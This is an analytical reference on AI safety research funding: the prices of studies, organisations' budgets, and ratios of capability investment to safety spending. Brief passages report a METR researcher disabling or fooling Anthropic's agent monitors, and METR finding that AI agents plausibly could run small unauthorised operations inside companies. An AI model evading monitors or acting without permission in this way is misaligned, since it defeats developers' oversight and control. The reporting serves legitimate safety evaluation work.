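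The table doesn't support that conclusion. Its column for the value of each answer contains only adjectives, so nobody can compare the value with the cost. Its figure for current spending has no breakdown. The costs are also inconsistent, because the same sums appear both as the total cost of research lasting two to five years and as annual budgets. A $30 million programme that lasts three years costs $10 million a year, so mistaking the total for an annual budget triples the apparent yearly cost. Spread over their timelines, the four items that have them would cost roughly $33–105 million a year. At the bottom of that range, the research would cost little more than the table's figure for current spending.

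The recommended sum could still be about right by luck. Checking this requires pricing studies that people have bought or could buy, and adding up the budgets of the organisations that do this work.

### What a study costs

Surveys and forecasts are cheap. Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces the record of a $345,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to AI Impacts, a small research group, for a survey of experts. If that grant fully funded the survey Jones cites, which had more than 2,500 AI researchers, each response cost less than $140. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to run its LEAP panel for three years, so the full cost is probably somewhat higher. A test of how well language models forecast cost $100,000,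 according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark*.

Desk research costs about as much as a survey or less. Epoch AI (2026) offered to do three studies, each lasting about three months, for anyone who would pay. They would cover whether running a model of a given ability will keep getting cheaper, whether developers will run short of training data, and who is adopting AI and for what. Epoch didn't publish a price, but it spent $5 million in 2025 and had 21 full-time staff, or about $240,000 per person. At that rate, three people working for three months would cost about $180,000.

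A randomised trial in a biology laboratory is more expensive. It is the most direct way to find out whether a model would help novices make biological weapons. Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, half of them using the model, and researchers compare how many in each group succeed. If each participant works 160 hours at $30 an hour, and the laboratory, materials and supervision cost twice as much as the wages, the trial costs about $14,400 per participant.

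A trial needs more participants if smaller effects matter. If 5% of novices succeed without a model, a trial of about 150 people has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% and costs about $2 million. A trial with the same chance of detecting a rise to 10% needs about 860 people and costs about $12 million. A regulator might well want the larger trial, since doubling the number of people able to make a pathogen would be serious. The results of either trial would apply only to the models that the participants used, so researchers would have to repeat it as models improve.

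METR also needs human participants to measure how long a task models can complete, because it defines a task's length by how long people take to do it. *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 update, includes measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Measuring the other 26 looks cheap. It would cost about $190,000 if three programmers did each task, taking 16 hours on average and charging $150 an hour.

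But the price rises quickly as models improve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time in METR's original plot at four months. At that rate, tasks must become eight times as long each year to stay equally far ahead of the models. On the same assumptions, twenty tasks of 200 hours each would cost about $1.8 million, and the equivalent set a year later about $14 million. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gives METR's older estimate of about seven months per doubling, which would still more than triple the cost every year.

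If the tests don't keep up with the models, the measurements become imprecise. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model could do some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had too few failures to locate the limit of its abilities. The top of the interval is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is about 15 months of progress if each doubling takes four months. A funder whose grants depended on whether AI was a year ahead of schedule would learn little from that measurement.

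METR has since added far longer tasks and tasks that require judgment. In one, models design new evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but they take more expert time. No program can check the answers, so experts have to mark them as well as set the human baseline.

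| Purchase | Approximate price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI experts | $0.35 million | Grant |
| Forecasting panel for two years | $1.1 million | Grant |
| Three-month study by three analysts | $0.2 million | Epoch AI's spending per person |
| Public tracker of AI data centres | $2.7 million | Grant |
| Biology trial with 150 novices | $2 million | Assumptions above |
| Biology trial with 860 novices | $12 million | Assumptions above |
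| Human times for 26 tasks of about 16 hours | $0.2 million | Assumptions above |
| Human times for 20 tasks of about 200 hours | $1.8 million | Assumptions above |

It would cost funders about $12 million a year to pay for one expert survey, one year of the forecasting panel, ten three-month studies, the data centre tracker, two small biology trials and measurements of how long people take on the 200-hour tasks. With the larger biology trials, the total would be about $32 million. Both totals are well below the Longterm Wiki's figure of $100–200 million, but they leave out the permanent teams that design tests, negotiate access to models and investigate incidents. Those teams account for most spending by organisations in this field.

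### What money can and can't settle

A price list also makes it easy to overlook questions that nobody sells answers to. Of the five uncertainties this reference began with, money can probably help most with the question of whether anyone can detect deception in models. Researchers can train a model to hide something and then see whether other researchers find it. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes a roughly similar competition that the foundation Schmidt Sciences is organising. Its red teams and blue teams will test interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

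Some of the best evidence on monitoring has cost little. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that watch its AI agents. At $300,000 a year per researcher, that comes to about $17,000. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, which matters because developers can read much of what current models write while reasoning. The main constraint on the work was getting Anthropic's permission, which a philanthropist can't buy.

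Funders can also pay for better measurements of how fast AI is advancing, but measurements of today's models don't settle how capable models will be in 2030, which depends partly on investments companies haven't made yet. Developers will produce some of the same answers in the course of their work.

No amount of spending would guarantee an answer to how hard alignment is, because a method that works on current models may still fail on more capable ones. Funders might spend a hundred times the price of an expert survey and still not know whether alignment is tractable, which is the question that mattered most to our funder's choice.

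A study can't discover whether rival states will cooperate, because their leaders haven't decided, and its findings might influence their decision. But a funder can pay to learn whether cooperation is practical. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is offering a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. The inspections would look for security risks such as leaks and AI systems escaping from sandboxes. If they worked, they would show that competitors can check on one another, although companies under the same government are an easier case than rival states. Our funder's ceiling for perfect information about coordination was about $12 million, so it should hesitate to pay that much for partial evidence.

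Research on how quickly governments respond to incidents would be affordable, but it would have little evidence to draw on. Forethought studies strategic questions about advanced AI, and its *2025 Fundraiser* sets out a 2026 budget of $4.1 million and about 13 full-time staff. That is roughly $320,000 per person, so this amount would fund one researcher for a year, enough time to write a careful history of how governments have responded to past technological accidents. Funding more researchers wouldn't increase the number of accidents to study, and few of those accidents would closely resemble an AI incident.

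The $12–32 million programme therefore buys good evidence on some questions and very little on others. The question that is most expensive to answer is not necessarily the most neglected, and a larger budget would not necessarily help answer every question.

### Which spending counts

Estimates of current spending on answers depend on what is counted. The narrow total includes organisations that mainly produce measurements, forecasts or analysis that a funder could sensibly pay for even if the work itself didn't change the risk. The broad total adds government testing bodies and policy research organisations, which produce information but also do a lot of other work. Both totals divide each multi-year grant by its length in years, and count money only under the organisation that spends it to avoid double counting.

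The rule leaves the nonprofit FAR.AI out of both totals because most of its planned work is meant to make AI systems safer or to train people who will, though some of it would change later decisions. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans to double FAR.AI's team to more than 30 researchers, who work on problems such as robustness and deception, and to train at least 20 fellows a year. A new division would develop ways to verify developers' claims about safety. If the funding commitments last two years and all of them counted, they would add about $15 million a year.

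In the spring of 2026, METR used access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents could start operating inside those companies without permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to do this on a small scale, but couldn't hide a large operation from a company that was actively investigating. This finding improves safety only through what the companies or their regulators do in response.

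Epoch AI also mostly produces information, but it acknowledges in *Funders* that many of its projects may help advance AI. *Funders* lists work paid for by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, for example. A developer can use a benchmark to see where its models need to improve, so spending on measurement may also affect risk.

### The ledger

Epoch's budget has changed so much that totals vary widely depending on the date. It spent $5 million in 2025. In January 2026, it was trying to raise $3 million and thought it could use another $10 million productively. By October, it had received a single $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving, well over the $13 million it had asked for. The grant is almost exactly a third of the three-year, $68 million renewal that Coefficient Giving announced, so it is probably the first instalment.

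METR has grown just as abruptly. It spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to the tax return data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. That year, a joint philanthropic project raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of it was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, more than eight times what it spent in 2024. It hasn't stated how many years the money covers, so the ledger entry is based on an assumed three years.

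Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, granted the Forecasting Research Institute $10.1 million over three years (*Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*). With the two-year panel grant, which appears to be separate, the institute receives about $3.9 million a year.

Governments spend more. The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year (around $88 million at $1.33 to the pound), according to the Indian newspaper Mint. Mint also reports that the institute got £240 million from the British government in 2025, which would pay for more than three and a half years at the current budget. Counting it as one year's spending would repeat the Longterm Wiki's mistake. The American equivalent gets $10 million a year. The broad total also includes the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank with a grant of $11.5 million over two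 years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*.

| Organisation | Last reported spending or budget, $ million a year | Latest funding, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 5.0 (2025) | 22.7 |
| METR | 8.2 (2024) | 23.7, if it lasts three years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Forethought | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| **Narrow total** | **21** | **54** |
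| UK AI Security Institute | 88 | 88 |
| US counterpart | 10 | 10 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| **Broad total** | **125** | **158** |
| AI Impacts | One survey, $0.35 million | Not in the totals |
| Apollo Research | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI developers' internal work | Unknown | Unknown |

The assumption about how long METR's commitments last affects the narrow total for current funding, but not enough to change the general picture. The total is $66 million if they cover two years and $48 million if they cover four. Both figures leave out RAND's share of Canary, for which METR's announcement doesn't give a period, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. One of Apollo's funders, the GTR AI Safety Fund, doesn't publish the size of its grants.

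The largest gap is the work developers do themselves. A company with 100 people testing its own models, at $500,000 per person including computing, would spend $50 million a year, almost as much as the whole narrow total. Nobody outside the companies can check that guess. More is publicly known about the developers' joint AI Safety Fund, but it is small. It started in October 2023 with a little over $10 million, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* now describes it as apparently winding down.

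Even when developers give outside researchers access, the public may not see all the findings. Newsroom America reports that METR claimed, in a heavily redacted study published in November 2026, that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Whether AI is having this effect is one of the more valuable facts a government could learn, but the study's value to everyone else depends on what was redacted.

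### Why the verdict depends on the total

The Longterm Wiki's figure of $20–30 million is close to the narrow total for last reported spending. It may have been a fair estimate for a few specialised nonprofits in 2024 or 2025, but it is out of date. Epoch's October grant alone would fall within that range.

| Current spending | Compared with $100–200 million a year | Compared with $33–105 million a year |
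|---|---|---|
| Narrow, last reported: $21 million | 11–21% of the target | 20–64% of the target |
| Narrow, latest funding: $54 million | 27–54% of the target | Within the range |
| Broad, latest funding: $158 million | Within the range | Above the range |

An advocate of more research could therefore cite $21 million and call for a large increase, while a sceptic could cite $158 million and say that funders have already met the target. Both totals come from real budgets, and the choice between them depends mainly on whether government testing counts, because the UK institute alone makes up more than half of the larger one.

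Counting that institute's whole budget probably overstates spending on information, because it also supports research meant to reduce risk directly, including The Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. If only half of its budget buys information, the broad total falls to about $114 million, near the bottom of the Wiki's range. Adding Nvidia's October 2026 promise of computing power for British safety and security research would raise the total. The company values it at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, but it hasn't said how much would go to measurement, and donated computing isn't equivalent to cash.

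Government spending on tests also does little to answer a philanthropist's questions. About nine-tenths of the broad total goes to four organisations (the two government bodies, METR and Epoch AI) that mainly measure what AI systems can do or track how quickly they are improving. The Forecasting Research Institute, Forethought and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy together get less than $14 million a year, and not all of that goes to the questions our funder faces. A larger testing budget might help the British government decide when to demand safeguards without helping our funder choose between technical research and governance work.

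This makes it hard to defend a broad claim that answers are neglected. The ledger better supports the narrower claim that funders spend little on strategic questions other than capabilities. Some of those questions are also the hardest to settle with money, so the small budgets might reflect a shortage of good studies as much as a lack of interest. The ledger can't show which explanation is right because it doesn't include what funders turned down.

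### How much all AI safety funders plan to give

The money these answers could redirect has grown much faster than the narrow total. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, last updated on 1 November 2026, lists how much each main funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its plan for all catastrophic risks |
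| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate by the bulletin |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a page it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give in all its areas |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | 100 | Its target for the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 | Mostly estimates |
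| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

The 2025 total omits some giving because Coefficient Giving's public list of grants is incomplete. The 2026 total is probably too high, because Coefficient Giving's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks and some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another. The bulletin's compiler doesn't think the double counting changes the overall picture much. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but by November it hadn't published a list of them.

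About $670 million of the 2026 total is easier to trace. Coefficient Giving's public lists showed $287 million by the autumn, and it had announced another $240 million that the lists didn't include, such as the $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Astralis, BlueDot Impact and Manifund account for most of the rest. Even this smaller sum includes conditional money and multi-year grants.

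Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization's total giving across all causes rose by more than 50% in 2025, and that it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as the year before. The $54 million narrow total is about 3% of planned AI safety funding for 2026, and 8% of the $670 million.

Those percentages don't show whether the share is too low. If the budget is fixed and returns are proportional to spending, spending 3% on answers breaks even when the answers make the remaining grants 3.1% more effective on average. Spending 8% requires an improvement of 8.7%. The 80% accurate study would have improved our funder's grants by almost 14% before costs, but only because the funder was fairly close to switching and would act on the result.

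Some evidence suggests that Epoch's work meets the first of these conditions. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy work, told Epoch AI that AI timelines are a key crux for his organisation's AI grants, and that its analysis of them often uses figures from Epoch's reports. If Coefficient Giving directs $1 billion a year and pays Epoch $22.7 million of it, Epoch's work has to make the rest about 2.3% more effective to break even. That seems achievable if timelines could move large grants, though Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety grantmaking thinks most of the safety work is worth funding whether timelines are short or long. Muehlhauser's comment comes from a survey that Epoch published to show its influence, so it is better evidence that grantmakers use the reports than that the reports have changed any grants.

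### Limits other than money

Extra funding increases research only if there are people to do it. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, described hiring as its main constraint even before its latest round of fundraising. She adds in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that fundraising partly determines whom METR can hire, because it competes with AI companies whose pay has risen very quickly. Pay made up about half of METR's spending in 2024, so a 50% increase in pay would make the same team cost roughly a quarter more to run.

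Business Standard reports that by 2026 METR had much more money but was still short of researchers. Some of the $71 million may therefore go to higher salaries or stay unspent for a while instead of funding more measurements. The ledger's latest-funding column is best read as what organisations could spend if they could hire enough staff.

METR can't fix the shortage of evaluators by raising more money, so a funder that wants more evaluations might get little by giving it another $1 million this year, even if its existing work is very valuable. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, gives grants of up to $200,000 to people moving into the field full-time. Five of these grants to help experienced engineers become evaluators would cost at most $1 million and would relieve the shortage.

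## Comparing research budgets with capability investment

People who think AI safety is neglected often compare its budget with what companies spend on building more powerful AI. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year. That is about 725 times a $1 billion budget for safety work, and 29,000 times a $25 million budget for research to resolve uncertainty.

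The argument that usually follows has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies invest vast sums in AI capabilities.
2. Funders spend little on safety research by comparison.
3. When people spend far more on creating a risk than on reducing it, the next dollar spent on reducing it does more good than it would elsewhere.
4. More safety research is therefore worth funding.

Most people who make the argument leave out the third premise, although the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Early research tends to find the easy results, which makes the premise sound plausible. But in Cotton-Barratt's model, the chance that another dollar solves a problem depends on how much people have already spent on that problem, and companies' spending on chips doesn't appear in the formula. Capability investment could still matter by making a solution more valuable or leaving less time to find one. A funder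 would need to estimate those effects separately, since the ratio doesn't measure them.

### What goes into the ratio

The first two premises are true on almost any count, but the size of the gap varies enormously. Mills cites $7 trillion for the next five years, an average of $1.4 trillion a year. Market Realist, citing Fortune, puts expected AI capital spending in the United States alone at $600 billion for 2026. *OpenAI Raises $110 Billion & Throws In With Amazon* (Dotan and Renbarger, 2026) describes a single company's fundraising round. Globaïa's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* puts the cost of training one model at $388 million.

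| Measure of capability investment | Ratio to $1 billion of safety work | Ratio to $25 million of uncertainty-resolving research |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast spending on scaling AI, $1.4 trillion a year | 1,400 to 1 | 56,000 to 1 |
| Four companies' capital spending, $725 billion | 725 to 1 | 29,000 to 1 |
| US AI capital spending, $600 billion | 600 to 1 | 24,000 to 1 |
| OpenAI's fundraising round, $110 billion | 110 to 1 | 4,400 to 1 |
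| Training one model, $388 million | 0.4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

Adding these sums together would count some money several times. Amazon is investing $50 billion in OpenAI, although $35 billion of that depends on performance targets. OpenAI has agreed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over eight years, and Amazon will need data centres to provide them. The same dollars could be counted as Amazon's investment in OpenAI, OpenAI's cloud contract and Amazon's capital spending.

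Much of the equipment will also serve customers. OpenAI's deal with Nvidia, for example, includes computing for inference (running finished models). If half of the $725 billion went on serving customers, the ratio of the remainder to $1 billion of safety work would be about 360 to 1. In Gan's model company, capability research gets only ten times as much compute as safety research. Some of the computing for customers should still count as capability investment, though, because the revenue from it helps pay for the next model.

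Capital spending also buys equipment that lasts for years, while a safety researcher's annual salary pays for one year of work. If the equipment lasts five years, $725 billion comes to $145 billion a year, and the ratio falls to 145 to 1. But capital spending excludes the salaries of capability researchers.

The safety budget is just as hard to define. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts only research on risks from advanced AI, and leaves out work on privacy, fairness, disinformation and jobs. Lists of grants also miss what developers spend on safeguards. Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *Anthropic’s Throwdown on AI Safety Almost Got Lost*, report that Anthropic's filter for bioweapons-related output raises the cost of running its models by about 5%. For a company that spends $10 billion a year running models, such a filter would cost $500 million, half the safety total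 in the 725 to 1 ratio. Someone counting only research could reasonably exclude the filter's cost.

Globaïa gives a range of 200 to 1,200 to 1 and acknowledges that the answer depends on how you count.

### Where the popular figures come from

The best-known ratio of capability investment to safety research funding is 10,000 to 1. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources* attributes it to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The page also compares more than $100 billion a year of spending on AGI with about $10 million of philanthropic safety research, which gives the same ratio.

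The $10 million is far too low for safety research as a whole. The same page puts total safety funding at $150–400 million a year, including more than $160 million from governments, so the ratio should be between 250 and 670 to 1. It also gives safety funding as 0.0004% of global GDP, which would be about $440 million in a $110 trillion world economy, for a ratio of roughly 230 to 1.

Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of a podcast with the technology critic Tristan Harris, attributes a different ratio, 2,000 to 1, to Russell. Russell may have given different figures at different times, or other people may have changed them in the retelling.

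The figure of 100 to 1 appears to come from counting people. The Longterm Wiki lists a ratio of 50–100 capability researchers to each safety researcher in the same row as 10,000 to 1. That ratio implies 55,000 to 110,000 people working on capabilities, given the wiki's estimate of 1,100 safety researchers. The wiki also cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that several thousand people work on major AI risks once company and university researchers are included. If the true number were 3,000, the ratio would be between 18 and 37 to 1.

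Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reaches a gloomier conclusion from a rough estimate of company staffing, suggesting that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Using headcounts avoids the problem of how to count data centres, but still requires deciding whether an engineer who makes a model more reliable works on safety or capabilities.

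People also cite a ratio of 33 to 1, whose origin is unclear. It would mean that safety gets about 3% as much as capabilities. Three percent of $725 billion is about $22 billion, roughly 12 times what the *AI safety funder bulletin* expects funders to give in 2026. The ratio therefore can't describe philanthropic funding, though it could describe staff numbers or one company's budget.

The Longterm Wiki also claims that the gap is widening, because the safety field is growing by 21–24% a year and capability research by 30–40%. But its headcounts for safety rise from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, an average of 40% a year. Growth slowed to about 22% in the last of those years, so the claim may be right about the present but doesn't describe the whole period.

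### What a ratio can show

A high ratio of capability investment to research budgets is a reasonable hint that cheap research opportunities remain. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) reports that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 advanced Nvidia chips in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Less than a thousandth of Meta's chips would have doubled Princeton's purchase. If universities are that short of computing power, they have probably left some useful experiments undone, though a funder would still have to find them.

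The ratio also shows that companies could afford a large increase in the safety budget by giving up a small share of their investment. One percent of $725 billion is $7.25 billion, nearly four times the bulletin's forecast of what all the main funders will give in 2026. But that doesn't establish what the increase would achieve.

Spending is also evidence of priorities. Companies buy chips because they expect to earn money from them, but most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to people outside the company. Weber and Renbarger report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that every developer will pay for safeguards like the bioweapons filter unless the law requires it. This difference in incentives is a better reason than the ratio to expect too little spending on safety, because it would apply even if the ratio were 10 to 1.

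Government budgets are weaker evidence. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft bill that would give the US government's AI testing centre $100 million a year, ten times the budget in the previous section's ledger. The bill would also make developers hire independent auditors, presumably at their own expense. A government could therefore do a lot for safety while spending little itself. House Democrats are set to oppose the bill, and Republican leaders are reportedly sceptical. Its poor prospects may be better evidence of political priorities than the size of the current budget is.

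### The same ratio with opposite verdicts

The ratio between research budgets and capability investment doesn't measure the value of the next dollar. Suppose two funders have $100 million each and face our funder's choice between technical research and governance work. They differ only in how likely they think it is that alignment is hard. Each could pay $3 million for a study of that question, which would be right 80% of the time and finish soon enough that the delay did no harm.

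| | Funder who thinks 40% | Funder who thinks 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Capability investment per dollar spent on answers | $29,000 | $29,000 |
| Expected cut in risk without the study, in basis points | 6.40 | 8.20 |
| Expected cut in risk with the study, after paying for it | 7.06 | 7.95 |
| Net value of the study | +0.66 | −0.25 |

A "hard" result would change the first funder's grant but not the second's, so the second would make the same grant with $3 million less to spend.

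If capital spending doubled, the ratio would rise to 58,000 to 1, but this wouldn't change whether either funder should buy the study. If the extra investment also doubled the risk that each grant could remove, the study would be worth 1.32 basis points to one funder and −0.49 to the other, so still only the first should buy it.

### Where the two budgets overlap

Capability work also produces knowledge about risk, because developers learn what their models can do by training and using them. The ratio of 29,000 to 1 leaves this out. If 0.1% of the $725 billion bought information about risk, that would be $725 million, 29 times the $25 million in the ratio. Including it would lower the ratio to less than 1,000 to 1.

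Outsiders may not get much of that information. Mills reports that leading companies' models now reveal less about how they reach their answers, even as the companies invite more outside evaluation. A funder should therefore subtract only the knowledge it expects to see before it has to act.

One objection to more safety funding is that safety work can also advance capabilities. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* argues that what matters is how fast alignment progresses relative to capabilities, and that extra safety money helps because it speeds up alignment many times more than capabilities.

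A high ratio gives that argument some support. If funders doubled safety spending from $1 billion to $2 billion, and a fifth of the new money also advanced capabilities, as in Gan's model, capability spending would effectively rise by $200 million, or about 0.03%.

But the effect of an idea doesn't depend on what it cost to discover. If a $1 million safety project found a way to make all the equipment that companies buy this year 0.1% more productive, the improvement would be worth about $725 million to them. The more companies invest, the more they gain from such a discovery. A high ratio of capability investment to safety spending can therefore increase the effect of an accidental contribution to capabilities, even though it makes safety work look harmless.

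Some organisations also contribute to both sides of the ratio. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists Anthropic's first two major funding rounds among the organisation's past investments. Money invested in an AI developer can pay for capability research, and the returns can later fund safety grants.

### How much money the field can absorb

Even if much useful work remains, funders may not be able to buy it quickly. METR's difficulty hiring evaluators is part of a wider shortage. The Longterm Wiki estimates that structured training programmes produce about 300 new safety researchers a year, and that the typical researcher has two to five years' experience. At Forethought's cost of about $320,000 per person, employing all 300 would cost about $96 million a year. Yet the bulletin projects that annual safety funding will rise by almost $1.3 billion between 2025 and 2026.

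The rest could pay for computing, higher salaries or experienced hires from other fields. Resolution's grant shows that computing alone can cost a lot.

Funders are also short of people to decide where the money goes. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists only two full-time staff at the OpenAI Foundation for an expected $250 million of grants, and 70 at Coefficient Giving for $1 billion. Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. If it made the same number from $1 billion, the average would be $4.4 million. Larger grants save staff time, but they favour organisations already big enough to use them, and a small team with an unusual idea may not need that much.

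Funders can hire staff more easily than they can buy access to unreleased models. The auditors proposed in the draft bill would have legal backing that a philanthropist can't provide, so changing the law might produce more evidence than increasing the research budget.

The next dollar may therefore do more good if spent on training or on hiring grantmakers than on research, however small the research budget is compared with capital spending. This is not a reason for funders to wait until enough researchers exist, because people won't train for jobs they don't expect anyone to fund.

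### Underfunded by orders of magnitude

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) makes a prominent case for a much larger budget by comparing safety spending with the amount that Jones's model recommends, rather than with capability investment. It puts global safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million and the ideal for the United States alone at $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, roughly 3,000 to 15,000 times as much.

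This is a better argument than the ratio, because Jones's model compares the benefits of more spending with its cost. But the multiple is already out of date. The same targets are about 160 to 810 times the $1.85 billion that the bulletin expects for 2026, and the $100 billion that Jones suggested in his August 2025 slides is 54 times that amount.

The answer also depends on the size of the risk. If all ten years of spending count as a cost, no spending is justified under the model for a 1% risk, but about $2.4 trillion a year is justified for a 5% risk, roughly 1,300 times the expected total for 2026. People who accept the same model but disagree about the risk can therefore conclude that safety gets too much money or that it should get over a thousand times as much. Neither conclusion would help a philanthropist choose between projects.

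### What the critics count

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches the culture of the technology industry, considers the same funding excessive. Fortune (2025) reports her finding that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. The donors include Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her work to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

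Weiss-Blatt's later total of nearly $3 billion combines money that funders have given with money they are expected to give. Her earlier count plus the bulletin's $1.85 billion for 2026 would come to about the same amount, so projections could well make up more than half of the later total. These projections are uncertain. Different versions of the bulletin put Longview Philanthropy's expected 2026 giving at $200 million and $350 million, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's Future Fund shows that promised money may never arrive.

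Funders' totals also include money for work on other subjects. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) finds that about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.3 million in allocations that year went to AI. The rest went to biosecurity and other causes, including fertility and mathematics. Counting the whole sum would overstate the fund's AI spending by about 18%. Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025, but some of its work concerns the welfare of AI systems. Errors of this size wouldn't overturn Weiss-Blatt's finding that the field has received a lot of money from a few people.

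Another count by critics is much larger. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article on a report by the Bull Moose Project, which claims that a network centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. At the bulletin's 2025 rate of $566 million a year, spending $5.9 billion on AI safety would take more than ten years, and funders gave much less in earlier years, so the total must include a lot besides AI safety grants. The report says the network has given more than $611 million to candidates and other recipients, a figure that includes political donations.

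One year of capital spending, at $725 billion, is about 240 times Weiss-Blatt's $3 billion. Her total could still be large for research and advocacy, which need far less equipment. Her total and the 725 to 1 ratio can both be accurate, but neither shows whether the money has been well spent.

Her point about the small number of donors matters more for the value of information. If the same few people choose most of the studies, those studies may share blind spots, and a second study will add less to the first. Decision-makers may also be less willing to act on the findings. Mills reports that some people distrust independent safety groups because the groups have close ties to the industry and share funders and investors with others in AI research.

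TNW describes a possible $40 billion a year in funding from AI companies' stock market listings. If all of it went to safety, the ratio of the four companies' capital spending to safety funding would fall to 18 to 1. But governments might have more reason to doubt evidence about AI companies if it came from organisations whose funding depended on those companies' share prices.
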